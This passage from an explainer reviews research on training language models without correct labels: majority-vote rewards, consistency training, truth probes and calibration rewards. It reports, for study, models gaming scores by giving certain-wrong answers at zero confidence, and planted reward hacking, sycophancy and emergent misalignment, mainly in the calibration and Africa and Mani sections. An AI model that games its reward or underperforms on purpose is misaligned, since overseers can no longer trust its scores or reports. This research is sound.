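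Training can also stall before it reaches this point. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, used majority-vote answers as labels to train Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition. Agreement rose much faster than in a run that used the correct answers, and it soon reached its ceiling, but accuracy levelled off around step 125. Someone who watched only agreement would have thought the majority-vote run was going better.

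Accuracy in that experiment rose from 7.5% to 22.1% with majority-vote reward, and to 62.7% with correct labels. This comparison exaggerates the difference in general ability, because the run with correct labels trained on the answers to the test problems. Yang and colleagues treat its score as an upper limit.

### Why wrong votes can still help

A trained model sometimes does better than a vote over its original responses, which would be impossible if its answer to each question just settled on the original majority. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite an example from the original TTRL experiments. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the accuracy of a 64-response vote by Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 66.4% to 85.2% after training. Even the trained model's single responses were right more often than the original vote.

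They attribute this to the model using the same parameters for every question and combining the adjustments from a whole batch of questions in each update. In the models they measured, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A single wrong label therefore does little damage, even to the model's answer to that question. Wrong labels are dangerous when many of them push the parameters in the same direction.

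Picture each question's adjustment as an arrow of length 1. Let B be the number of arrows and ρ their average alignment, which is 1 if they all point the same way and 0 if their directions are unrelated. Then

length of the combined arrow = √(B × (1 + (B − 1)ρ))

Adjustments from correct labels point in slightly similar directions, presumably because habits that help with one maths problem also help with others. Wilson and colleagues measured an average alignment of about 0.022 on questions with a correct majority. At that level, 256 adjustments, each represented by an arrow of length 1, combine into an arrow about 41 long. The errors that wrong votes introduce had almost no alignment. If 64 of the 256 labels are wrong in unrelated ways, and each error also has length 1, the errors combine into an arrow about 8 long. In larger batches, the errors are even smaller relative to the useful part.

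To test whether the pattern of errors matters more than their number, the researchers corrupted some of the rewards in a set based on correct answers. They either flipped rewards at random or followed a rule that marked the longest right responses wrong and the shortest wrong responses right. The last column of the table gives the estimated match between the direction of the resulting update and that of the correct update in a very large batch. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means the resulting update points away from the correct one.

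| Source of errors | Share of rewards that are wrong | Match with the correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| Flips by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

(The 1.01 reflects estimation error, since the true value can't exceed 1.) Random mistakes left the direction intact, while the same number of mistakes that followed a shared rule nearly destroyed it. Mistakes from majority votes behaved like random ones.

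The same effect appeared in training. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The researchers estimate that the majority-vote update still raised the expected share of right answers on 82% of them, because the other questions outweighed the wrong label. The model also improved on hard MATH-500 problems that it had not trained on. Its majority answer was wrong on 66 of these problems at the start. After 20 training steps, 13 of those majorities had become correct, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would produce, and few correct majorities had become wrong.

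Most of the improvement was still of the kind in the two-question example. The table gives the gains of Qwen3-4B over all 500 problems.

| Reward | Gain in accuracy of single responses | Gain in accuracy of a 64-response vote |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Correct answers | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

Rewarding majority-vote answers and rewarding correct answers look almost equally good when models are judged by single responses. Judging them by a 64-response vote largely removes the benefit of merely becoming more consistent, and by that measure majority-vote reward brought only about a quarter of the gain that correct answers did. Zhang and colleagues found that the two rewards did about equally well, but they compared single responses. Their Qwen2.5-3B model scored 67.8% on MATH-500 after majority-vote training and 67.4% after training on correct answers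 with a standard method.

Doubling the batch did not close the gap that Wilson and colleagues found, so something other than misdirected individual updates must explain it. The cause may be small errors that add up over time. Over nine steps, the errors they measured accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Their training results come from one small Qwen model. Earlier research had found that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so some of the gain may have come from training of any kind.

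The batch-level explanation fits the failures as well as the successes. A habit of answering 0 biases every answer in the same way, so the errors would not cancel out. Wilson and colleagues also expect problems if a model holds a widespread misconception or sees the same questions so often that its errors on them build up. Rahman and colleagues used 1,024 questions in batches of 64, so their model would have seen the whole set about 50 times by the time it was answering 0. The AIME run had only 30 questions. Wilson and colleagues followed their own run for 20 steps.

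Tolerance for wrong labels also depends on the model. In a separate experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept most of their gains in maths and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted. Llama models got worse at 50%, and so did a Qwen model on puzzles about graphs and grids, which were unlike most of what it had seen before. On maths, Llama learned to match the wrong labels almost as fast as the right ones.

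### How a wrong majority locks in

The model's most likely answer doesn't always win the vote. On the first question of the example, the model gives the wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time, but in a group of eight responses the right answer gets more votes than the wrong one about 36% of the time. If this happens in the first few groups, the right answer can become more likely than the wrong one and stay that way.

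Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, measured how often such upsets occur. They count a question as locked in when one answer reaches a probability of 95%. In the question sets on which they continued training for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in, and no other answer later overtook the leading one. The result is usually settled well before an answer reaches 95%, because the reward widens the lead of whichever answer gets more votes.

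In the simplest case, where updating one answer doesn't disturb the others, the runner-up's chance of winning is approximately

P(runner-up wins) = P(Z > gap / (σ√η))

Here Z is a random number from the standard bell curve. The gap is the leader's initial advantage, the difference between the logarithms of the two answers' probabilities. The step size η is how far each update moves the model, and σ reflects the randomness in the votes over the whole race. The formula applies when the two answers start with similar probabilities and the steps are small.

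If the gap equals one standard deviation of the accumulated luck, the runner-up wins about 16% of the time. Cutting the step size to a quarter halves the effect of luck, which lowers that chance to about 2%. Slower training therefore makes the initial majority answer more likely to win, whether it is right or wrong. Larger steps give a right answer in second place a better chance of winning, but they equally raise the risk that a right answer with a narrow lead loses.

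In a real model, an update to one answer also shifts others. Suppose answers A and B lead, and the model's parameters tie A closely to an unpopular answer C. Each update that makes C less likely then also makes A less likely, which helps B. Hwang and colleagues measured these links before training and used them to simulate how the answers would compete. Their simulations predicted the winning answer better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. They tested three models on multiple-choice questions with short answers, so the method may not work for long solutions.

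A developer could use such forecasts to find the questions most likely to go either way, but not to determine which answer is right.

### What exploration can and cannot prevent

Developers try to prevent collapse by adding exploration, meaning anything in training that keeps the model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang analysed several such methods for a single question. Sampling more randomly changes only how fast the model collapses. Another method pulls the model towards giving every answer the same probability. One answer still takes over if the pull is weak, while a strong pull makes the model treat all the answers as equally likely, like the doctor who says 50% for every child. In between, the result depends on where the model started.

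A bonus for rare answers works better. In the version that Hwang and Hwang studied, each response gets a bonus of c × ln(N/k), where N is the group size, k is the number of responses that share its answer, and c sets the bonus's strength. If seven of eight responses agree, each of the seven gets about 0.13c and the other gets about 2.08c.

- Each of the seven earns 1 for matching the majority plus 0.13c as a bonus.
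- The odd one out earns only its bonus, 2.08c.

The rare answer comes out ahead if c is above about 0.51. Below that, the majority keeps growing until it takes over.

The bonus also has to be added at the right point in the calculation. Many training programs divide the rewards in a group by their standard deviation, which is 0.33 when seven responses earn 1 and one earns 0. This roughly triples the majority reward, so a bonus added afterwards has to be about three times as strong to stop a nearly complete collapse.

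Hwang and Hwang tested this on their 128 maths problems. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems whose answers were not nearly unanimous at the start had collapsed onto one answer by step 200. Adding a bonus with a strength of 0.6 before the division reduced this to between 0% and 2%, but adding it afterwards had almost no effect.

Preventing collapse did not make the model more accurate. The last column of the table shows the accuracy when a separate scoring model picks the best of 32 responses.

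| Model | Single responses | Best of 32, picked by a scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | 60.3% |
| Majority-vote reward | 48.1% | 52.6% |
| Majority-vote reward with bonus | 36.5% | 56.9% |

With the bonus, at least one of 32 responses was right on 71% of the problems, compared with 56% without it. But the bonus also removed nearly all the improvement in single responses, and someone with a good scoring model would have done best to use the original model without this training. The researchers had chosen a set of problems where the majority answer was wrong half the time, so the trade-off may be less severe on an ordinary set.

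Exploration of this kind also can't turn a wrong majority into a right one. Hwang and Hwang proved that if training on a single question treats all answers alike, the order of their probabilities never changes. To overtake the wrong answer, the right one would first have to become equally probable, and from then on training would change both by the same amount, so they would stay equal. A stronger bonus can keep the right answer's probability at 35% instead of letting it vanish, but it can't make that answer the most probable.

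The proof describes the average course of training on one question. It doesn't rule out a minority answer overtaking the majority by chance, which Hwang and colleagues studied, or training on other questions in the batch helping to correct a wrong majority. To correct a wrong majority reliably, training needs information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A program that checks answers can supply this information, and a logical link to a related question might too.

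Zhang and colleagues looked for this information in the model's reasoning, rewarding responses whose intermediate steps already pointed to the final answer. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, about 82% of the steps in correct responses did so, compared with 24% in incorrect ones. But Qwen2.5-3B scored only 0.4 points higher on MATH-500 with this method than with majority-vote reward. Yang and colleagues gave more weight to confident answers and less to questions on which the responses hardly varied. This raised accuracy on the AIME problems from 22.1% to 23.5%, far below the 62.7% they reached with correct labels.

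Rahman and colleagues got larger gains by teaching the model more before the voting began. They first trained a Llama model on worked solutions to 43,500 maths problems, keeping only solutions that ended in the right answer. Majority-vote reward then improved its results, and improved them further if they had also trained the model on a large collection of mathematical text. Training on the same problems with the reasoning removed did not have this effect.

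## Does training for consistency across related questions make a model more truthful?

Training a model to give matching answers to related questions can make it more truthful, but not reliably. It works best when combined with other evidence of what is true, such as correct answers or retrieved documents. Without such evidence, a model can pass a consistency check by giving every question the same answer or by making the same mistake every time.

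Majority-vote reward compares a model's answers to a single question. Comparing answers to different questions gives more chances to catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

### The hope that truths fit together

A false statement often contradicts true ones, which never contradict each other. Suppose a model answers that the Danube flows through Vienna, that it flows into the Black Sea, and that it never leaves Germany. Vienna and the Black Sea are outside Germany, so these answers can't all be true. The model could remove the contradiction by changing its one wrong answer, but to keep that answer it would have to change the two right ones. If a model is right about most things, making its answers consistent might correct some of its mistakes.

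Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training models to be consistent across related questions. The usual methods judge each answer separately, so they miss faults that show up only when someone compares answers. One such fault is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. A model might praise an essay when the user claims to like it and criticize the same essay when the user claims to dislike it, and each reply could look reasonable by itself.

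Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give a general formula that covers many methods of this kind:

consistency loss = average of d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))

Here x is a prompt, and τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of altering it or of sampling a response to it. The function f extracts whatever the trainer wants to keep the same, such as the final answer or the model's internal activations, and d measures the difference between the two results. Training reduces the average difference.

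Pres and colleagues extend the idea to questions with other logical relations. The trainer specifies how the questions are related and what that implies for their answers, and penalizes the model when its answers break the rule. For example, two wordings of one question should get the same answer, while a statement and its opposite should get opposite answers.

The correct answer doesn't appear anywhere in this loss. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with ordinary training:

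total loss = error on questions with known answers + λ × inconsistency

The number λ sets how much consistency counts. Without the first term, they warn, training may find a trivial solution.

### A model that answered "Yes" to everything

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports a trivial solution that arose while training MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. The model sometimes changed its diagnosis when a question was reworded. For one chest X-ray, it answered a confident yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" and a hesitant no to "Is pleural fluid present?", although the two questions mean the same thing.

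The researchers first trained the model only to give the same probabilities of yes and no to both wordings of a question. It soon answered "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed. Its answers to different wordings then matched almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell to chance.

They then added an equally weighted loss for wrong answers and trained on 500 pairs of questions. On 158 test questions, the share of answers that changed with the wording fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On X-rays from another collection, the share of changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

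The added loss prevented the collapse, but it required correct answers, and consistency training was supposed to work without them. On the main test, the model became much more consistent but no more accurate. Consistency is still useful to a radiologist, who should not get a different diagnosis after rewording a question.

### Open questions and retrieved documents

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) had better results from consistency training alone. Its models answered questions using documents found by a search program. Rewording a question could bring up different documents, so the answer could change because of the documents as well as the wording. During training, the model answered several paraphrases of each question, and each answer earned a reward for sharing words with the answers to the other paraphrases.

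The table shows how this affected Qwen2.5-3B's results on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. An exact match means the model gave only the expected answer. The next column also counts longer responses that contain the expected answer.

| Reward | Exact match | Contains the right answer | Consistent across paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0% | 58.0% | 73.0% |
| Consistency only | 51.5% | 59.0% | 79.0% |
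| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 68.0% | 81.8% |

Consistency training raised exact matches by 9.5 points, but the share of responses that contained the right answer rose by only one point. Most of the improvement must have come from the model giving right answers without extra words, rather than from knowing more. The reward may have encouraged this, because extra words make two answers less likely to match.

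Adding the consistency reward to the accuracy reward had a larger effect. With both rewards, 68.0% of responses contained the right answer, compared with 60.4% with the accuracy reward alone. The consistency reward seems to have helped the model learn more from the correct answers it was given.

The researchers also trained models on questions that need longer answers, without rewarding correct answers. A larger language model judged whether the answers were right. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 74% to 78% on ELI5, a set of questions that ask for simple explanations, and fell from 61% to 59% on Natural Questions. The drop may be noise, since accuracy there ranged from 59% to 63% when the researchers varied how many answers they compared.

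The study suggests that consistency can improve accuracy because correct answers recur across different wordings and documents, while invented ones vary. If four sets of documents give the year a bridge opened and a fifth leaves it out, the model is rewarded for answering with that year rather than an invented one. The documents supply information from outside the model, which a vote among its own unaided answers can't do, but they won't help if they all repeat the same error.

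It is less clear why these models did not collapse like the medical one, since giving every question the same answer would have earned full reward here too. One possible reason is that the medical questions all had the same two possible answers, so "Yes" was always available, while open questions have no shared answer to start from. For the longer answers, the researchers also penalized the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

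This training also depends on good paraphrases. The researchers used another model to write them, and at first some changed the meaning. For example, the model rewrote "What nationality was Person X?" as a question about the person's ethnic background, which can have a different answer. Rewarding a model for giving both questions the same answer would teach it a mistake. For questions with short answers, the researchers solved this by showing the paraphrasing model the correct answer, so even the consistency-only training on TriviaQA relied indirectly on correct answers.

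### Looking for truth inside the model

A model may repeat a common misconception even when someone could work out the right answer from the numbers it computes internally. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed finding such hidden knowledge by looking for something inside the model that behaves consistently, as truth does. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, trains a probe, which is a simple formula that turns the model's internal numbers into a probability. The model itself is not trained.

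For each question, the researchers make two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They feed both to the model, record its internal numbers, and remove the average difference between texts that end in "Yes" and texts that end in "No". The probe then gives each text a probability of being true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, the loss for that question is

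loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. The second penalizes hedging, since otherwise the probe could make the first term zero by giving 50% to everything.

| Probability for "Yes" | Probability for "No" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The top two rows have the same loss, although one is right about cats and the other is wrong. Swapping the two probabilities for any selection of questions would leave the probe's loss unchanged.

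In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, whether or not it relates to truth. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question. The probe's answer flips with every negation, as truth does, even though it depends only on the number of letters in the question.

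The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. In practice, a probe tends to pick up whatever stands out most in the model's activations, which may be the truth. Farquhar and colleagues found that Contrast-Consistent Search was good at telling whether ordinary film reviews were positive or negative.

They then gave the reviews another conspicuous feature by adding the word "Banana" to the end of a random half and "Shed" to the end of the others, and fed them to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy at recognising positive reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, had learned to detect which word was at the end, some of them perfectly.

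Real texts rarely end in "Banana" or "Shed", but they often contain opinions. In another experiment, the text described Alice as an expert on film reviews and added a randomly chosen opinion from her. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. When the task was to sort texts by topic and Alice's views were described only in general terms, nearly half of the probes still learned her opinion on the texts where it differed from the right answer. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when the text repeated the opinion several times.

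Farquhar and colleagues also question how much the consistency rule contributed to the original success. They cite Emmons, who found that a standard statistical method with no rule about probabilities summing to 1 was about 97% to 98% as effective. This method finds the direction in which the differences between the paired texts vary most.

They expect later methods to have a similar problem. A language model can imitate many people, so it must represent what they would believe as well as what is true. A person's beliefs can be just as consistent as the truth, so consistency alone can't show whether a probe has found the truth or someone's beliefs.

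### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tries to find what a model knows without fitting a probe. It searches for a set of labels, such as "true" or "false" for each statement in a list, that make sense together. To test a set, it hides one label at a time and shows the model all the others as examples. The set scores well if the model gives the hidden labels a high probability.

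Trivial solutions can also score well. If every statement is labeled "true", for instance, each label is easy to guess from the rest. The method therefore subtracts a penalty for labels that contradict each other, such as marking two incompatible answers to a sum as true. According to the study, even simple, general rules for spotting contradictions are enough.

This test is stricter than the loss in Contrast-Consistent Search, which checks each question separately. Labels based on the number of letters would satisfy that loss perfectly, but they would be hard for a model to predict from examples unless it detected the pattern. The stricter test can use everything the model has learned about how statements relate to each other.

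Farquhar and colleagues' objection still seems to apply to labels that follow a familiar point of view. If Alice's opinion appeared in every text, labels that matched it would be easy to predict, and logically consistent as long as Alice was. The same goes for a popular misconception that shapes the answers to many questions. The method favours labels that the model finds predictable. These will often be the true ones, but someone has to confirm that by checking some of them against known answers.

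### Repairing a forecaster's probabilities

Paleka and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy when they made a forecaster more consistent, even though trivial solutions should be harder to find when a model's probabilities must obey many rules at once. Their method helps explain this result.

Their measure of inconsistency, the profit an opponent could guarantee, treats the forecaster's probabilities as opening prices and lets the opponent choose new ones. If the opponent raises the price of an event from 50% to 60% and the event happens, it earns the difference between the logarithms of the two prices. If the event doesn't happen, it loses the difference between the logarithms of 50% and 40%. The opponent chooses the prices that give it the largest profit in the worst case. For an event with probability a and its opposite with probability b, that profit is

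profit = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The profit is zero if a and b sum to 1. It is about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, and 0.0001 for 50% and 51%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they give the opponent about 0.057, because an error of the same size yields more profit near certainty.

Consistency tracked accuracy more closely for some rules and questions than for others. In the table, a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters had worse Brier scores.

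| Rule | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| A and B = A × (B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its opposite sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

On the news questions, models whose probabilities for an event and its opposite came closer to summing to 1 were, if anything, less accurate. How well models followed rules about conditional probabilities predicted accuracy much better, perhaps because those rules are harder to follow without understanding how events are related. The researchers compared a limited set of forecasters, and part of the correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

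Paleka and colleagues repaired the forecasts using the opponent's best prices, which are always coherent. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini for the probability of an event and of its opposite, then replaced the first forecast with the opponent's price. For example, forecasts of 50% and 60% would become about 45% and 55%. This method is coherent projection under the logarithmic score. The researchers also applied it to paraphrases and to a rule about evidence, and repeated some repairs up to four times.

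The repaired forecasts did better on the checks used to repair them, especially the one for opposites, but not reliably on other checks.

The lack of a gain in accuracy is compatible with the proof that coherent projection always improves the score, because the guaranteed gain is tiny. Changing 50% and 60% to 45% and 55% lowers the total squared error over the two questions by 0.005, which is very hard to detect in a real test. The guarantee also covers only the two forecasts together, and the program reports just one of them. If the event happens, a forecast of 50% scores better than one of 45%.

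A forecaster could also pass the checks for paraphrases, opposites and evidence by answering 50% to every question, as Paleka and colleagues point out. They expect it to be much harder to pass a wide variety of checks without a consistent picture of the world. They suggest that trainers could draw the checks at random, or have a second model look for ones the forecaster is likely to fail. Both would make the checks harder to game, but a forecaster with a consistent and mistaken picture of the world would still pass.

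### Training models that already have a fault

If consistency training strengthens whatever a model does consistently, it could strengthen bad habits along with good ones. Africa and Mani tested this on copies of seven models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They planted one of four faults in each copy, then gave it consistency training.

- Reward hacking: the model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, for example by writing a program that only returns the answers in the test.
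- Emergent misalignment: after training on risky financial advice, the model gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects too.
- Spurious correlation: the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.
- Sycophancy: the model agrees with users who give a wrong answer to a maths problem.

The sycophancy came from only about 20 examples, in which users gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The model learned to confirm users' answers in general, including wrong ones.

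Each model then went through one of seven kinds of consistency training. In five of them, the model wrote responses to new prompts and trained on a selection or revision of its own work:

- Self-confidence picks the response to which the model gives the highest average probability.
- Diverse decoding generates responses in three different ways and lets a separate ranking model choose.
- Multi-view consistency keeps a response only if the model gives a matching answer when it reasons step by step or uses another format.
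- Self-refinement has the model improve its own draft.
- Self-rewarding has the model score its own response and train on the response with its score.

The other two methods compare a plain prompt with one that contains a misleading cue, such as the user's own guess. Bias-augmented consistency training teaches the model to respond to the misleading prompt as it would to the plain one. Activation consistency training matches the model's internal activations across the two prompts instead of its responses.

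These methods fit the general formula only loosely. Self-refinement and self-rewarding, for example, don't compare answers to related questions. The study therefore tests training models on their own judgement as much as it tests training for consistency.

The paper reports 602 training runs, though its totals for the four faults add up to 682. The table gives the share of runs in which each fault became less common. The last two columns show the average change in percentage points for the five methods that train on the model's own responses and for a control called greedy self-training.

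| Planted fault | Rate before training | Runs in which it fell | Change, five methods | Change, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | 63% of 175 | −9.1 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 72% of 160 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | 50% of 173 | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 78% | 25% of 174 | +4.2 | −0.7 |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment fell in most runs, but sycophancy fell in only a quarter. Results varied widely between runs and methods, which the averages don't show. Diverse decoding reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points, while three of the other methods reduced it by less than 3.

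The two methods that use paired prompts appeared to work best against reward hacking, cutting it by about 50 points, but they may have done so by damaging the models. Models averaged 0.28 and 0.26 on MMLU after these two methods, compared with about 0.52 after the others. Guessing scores 0.25. A model that can barely answer questions may also be unable to exploit a flaw in the scoring. The paper's averages for individual models don't fit these figures, so the extent of the damage is uncertain.

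### Was consistency responsible?

For the control, each model generated responses by choosing the most likely word at each step, then trained on them without any comparison, scoring or selection. Even so, reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from training a model on its own ordinary responses to new prompts rather than from making it more consistent. Only a few methods, including diverse decoding, clearly beat the control on reward hacking.

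Africa and Mani's other tests support the same conclusion. If picking the highest-scoring response caused the reduction in a fault, high-scoring responses should show that fault less often than low-scoring ones. In most cases the difference was less than ten percentage points. Reward hacking also fell about as much, or more, when there was only one candidate and so nothing to select, as when there were several.

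They conclude that scoring and selection did increase sycophancy, because the average hardly changed in the control but rose under four of the five methods. The evidence for this is weaker. Sycophancy fell in only 30% of the control runs, not much more than the 25% for the consistency methods. In direct comparisons, only multi-view consistency was reliably worse than the control. High-scoring responses were also no more sycophantic overall than low-scoring ones, so it is unclear how selection could have caused the increase.

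The researchers suggest that sycophancy is more stable than reward hacking. Sycophantic replies follow a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, so they survive changes in wording and format. Reward hacking takes many forms, such as repeating a question to raise a count or guessing the tests, so requiring consistency may disrupt it. As evidence, they compared responses from an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model and found that these differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. However, this comparison measures how much two models differ from each other, not how much one model's responses change when the prompt does.

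Larger models also behaved differently. In ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, the five methods never reduced reward hacking and raised it by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell every time. The researchers suspect that larger models exploit flaws more systematically, which would make this behavior more stable. Ten runs are only weak evidence, but they suggest that results from small models may not carry over to large ones.

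### Why earlier studies found less sycophancy

Earlier studies by Chua and colleagues and by Irpan and colleagues found that training with paired prompts reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute this to the use of ordinary models, which usually respond well to the plain prompt, so training carries the good response over to the misleading prompt. Their own models were already sycophantic, so the responses they learned from were often sycophantic too.

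This explanation fits the principle that consistency training spreads whatever the model already does, but the study doesn't test it directly. In the paper's example, the plain prompt is a question about the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 with no guess from the user, so the model has nothing to agree with. The damage to the models' general ability might also have made them more likely to agree.

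Later work supports the claim that ordinary models respond differently. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) used consistency training to reduce sycophancy in ordinary instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions and respond helpfully. Africa is also an author of that study.

Instruction tuning made a large difference even among the models with planted sycophancy. Africa and Mani compared two versions of Llama-3.1-8B under the five methods that train on a model's own responses. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the version without instruction tuning but fell by only 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned one. They conclude that developers should correct sycophancy before consistency training and test for it again afterwards.

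Even when training with paired prompts works as intended, it can only make the model as truthful as it already is without a suggested answer. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly when asked plainly, but only 60% when the user suggests a wrong answer. If training makes it ignore the suggestion completely, its accuracy when users suggest wrong answers will rise to 80%. It will still get the other 20% wrong, and will give the same wrong answers with or without a suggestion.

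## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for calibrated confidence?

A model rewarded for calibrated confidence can learn to show users which of its answers to trust. If the reward is badly balanced, the model can instead learn to give useless, wrong answers that are perfectly calibrated because it reports zero confidence in them.

Calibration training needs someone who knows the right answers, so a model can't earn full reward by confidently repeating a mistake, which it can do in consistency training. The weakness of calibration training is that the model both chooses the answer and predicts whether it is right.

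### Why a wrong answer can earn the most

Suppose a model answers a question, states a confidence q, and receives only a Brier score as its reward, with a minus sign so that higher is better. A right answer earns −(1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the model's chance of being right is p and it honestly states q = p, its average reward is

−p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = −p(1 − p)

This is 0 when p is either 1 or 0. A model that is certain to be right gets the maximum score, but so does one that writes nonsense and states a confidence of zero. An honest attempt with a 90% chance of success scores −0.09 on average, so even a very good model would score higher by writing nonsense.

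A model rewarded only on its Brier score can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. A meteorologist forecasting rain can't exploit the score this way, because a meteorologist can't change the weather.

The remedy in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, described earlier, is to add 1 for a right answer. The average reward for an honest attempt is then

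p − p(1 − p) = p²

which always rises with p. A deliberate error still earns 0, but any attempt with some chance of success earns more.

The remedy depends on the balance between the two parts. If the trainers double the Brier penalty, the average becomes

p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p

which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.3, an honest attempt earns −0.12, and a deliberate error with zero confidence earns 0. The logarithmic score causes more trouble, because its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. Here the reward is 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and an honest attempt pays only if its chance of success is above about 65%.

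The table gives the average reward when the model states its true chance of being right.

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | 1 if right, with Brier penalty | 1 if right, with doubled Brier penalty | 1 if right, with log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberate error) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
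| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

All four rewards encourage honest confidence, as proper scoring rules do. This does not protect against nonsense answers, because a model that answers with nonsense and 0% confidence is still being honest.

"Deliberate" is shorthand, since the model needs no plan to fail.

### Better scores from fewer right answers

The Brier score and discrimination can be used to detect an assessor who is calibrated but ignorant, though both can fail when the assessor controls the outcome.

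Suppose half of a model's questions are easy and half are hard. The model has a 90% chance of being right on each easy question and a 30% chance on each hard one, and it reports those probabilities as its confidence. Now suppose it instead answers every hard question with nonsense and reports zero confidence in those answers.

| | Tries every question | Gives up on the hard half |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 45% |
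| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 0.45 | 0.405 |
| Reward with doubled Brier penalty | 0.30 | 0.36 |

When the model gives up, its discrimination more than doubles and its Brier score falls by 70%, because it can now identify half its answers as certainly wrong. The damage shows only in its accuracy. The model still earns more reward by trying under the ordinary Brier penalty, but not when that penalty is doubled.

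Overall accuracy might not show the damage either. A model usually improves on easy questions during training, which can hide its failure on hard ones.

### Which models gave up

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models learn to do this. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and four sets of questions. BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain maths problems. HotpotQA asks the model to combine facts from several passages supplied with the question. The fourth set is a modified version of HotpotQA in which the researchers removed two passages at random, so the model sometimes had to answer without the facts it needed.

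When the Brier score or the log score was the only reward, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets. The table shows the results for rewards that also gave credit for correct answers.

| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, medium | Modified HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63% | 43% | 21% | 32% | 42% |
| With Brier penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% | 31% | 40% |
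| With doubled Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% | 32% | 0% |
| With log penalty | 20% | 6% | 2% | 27% | 0% |

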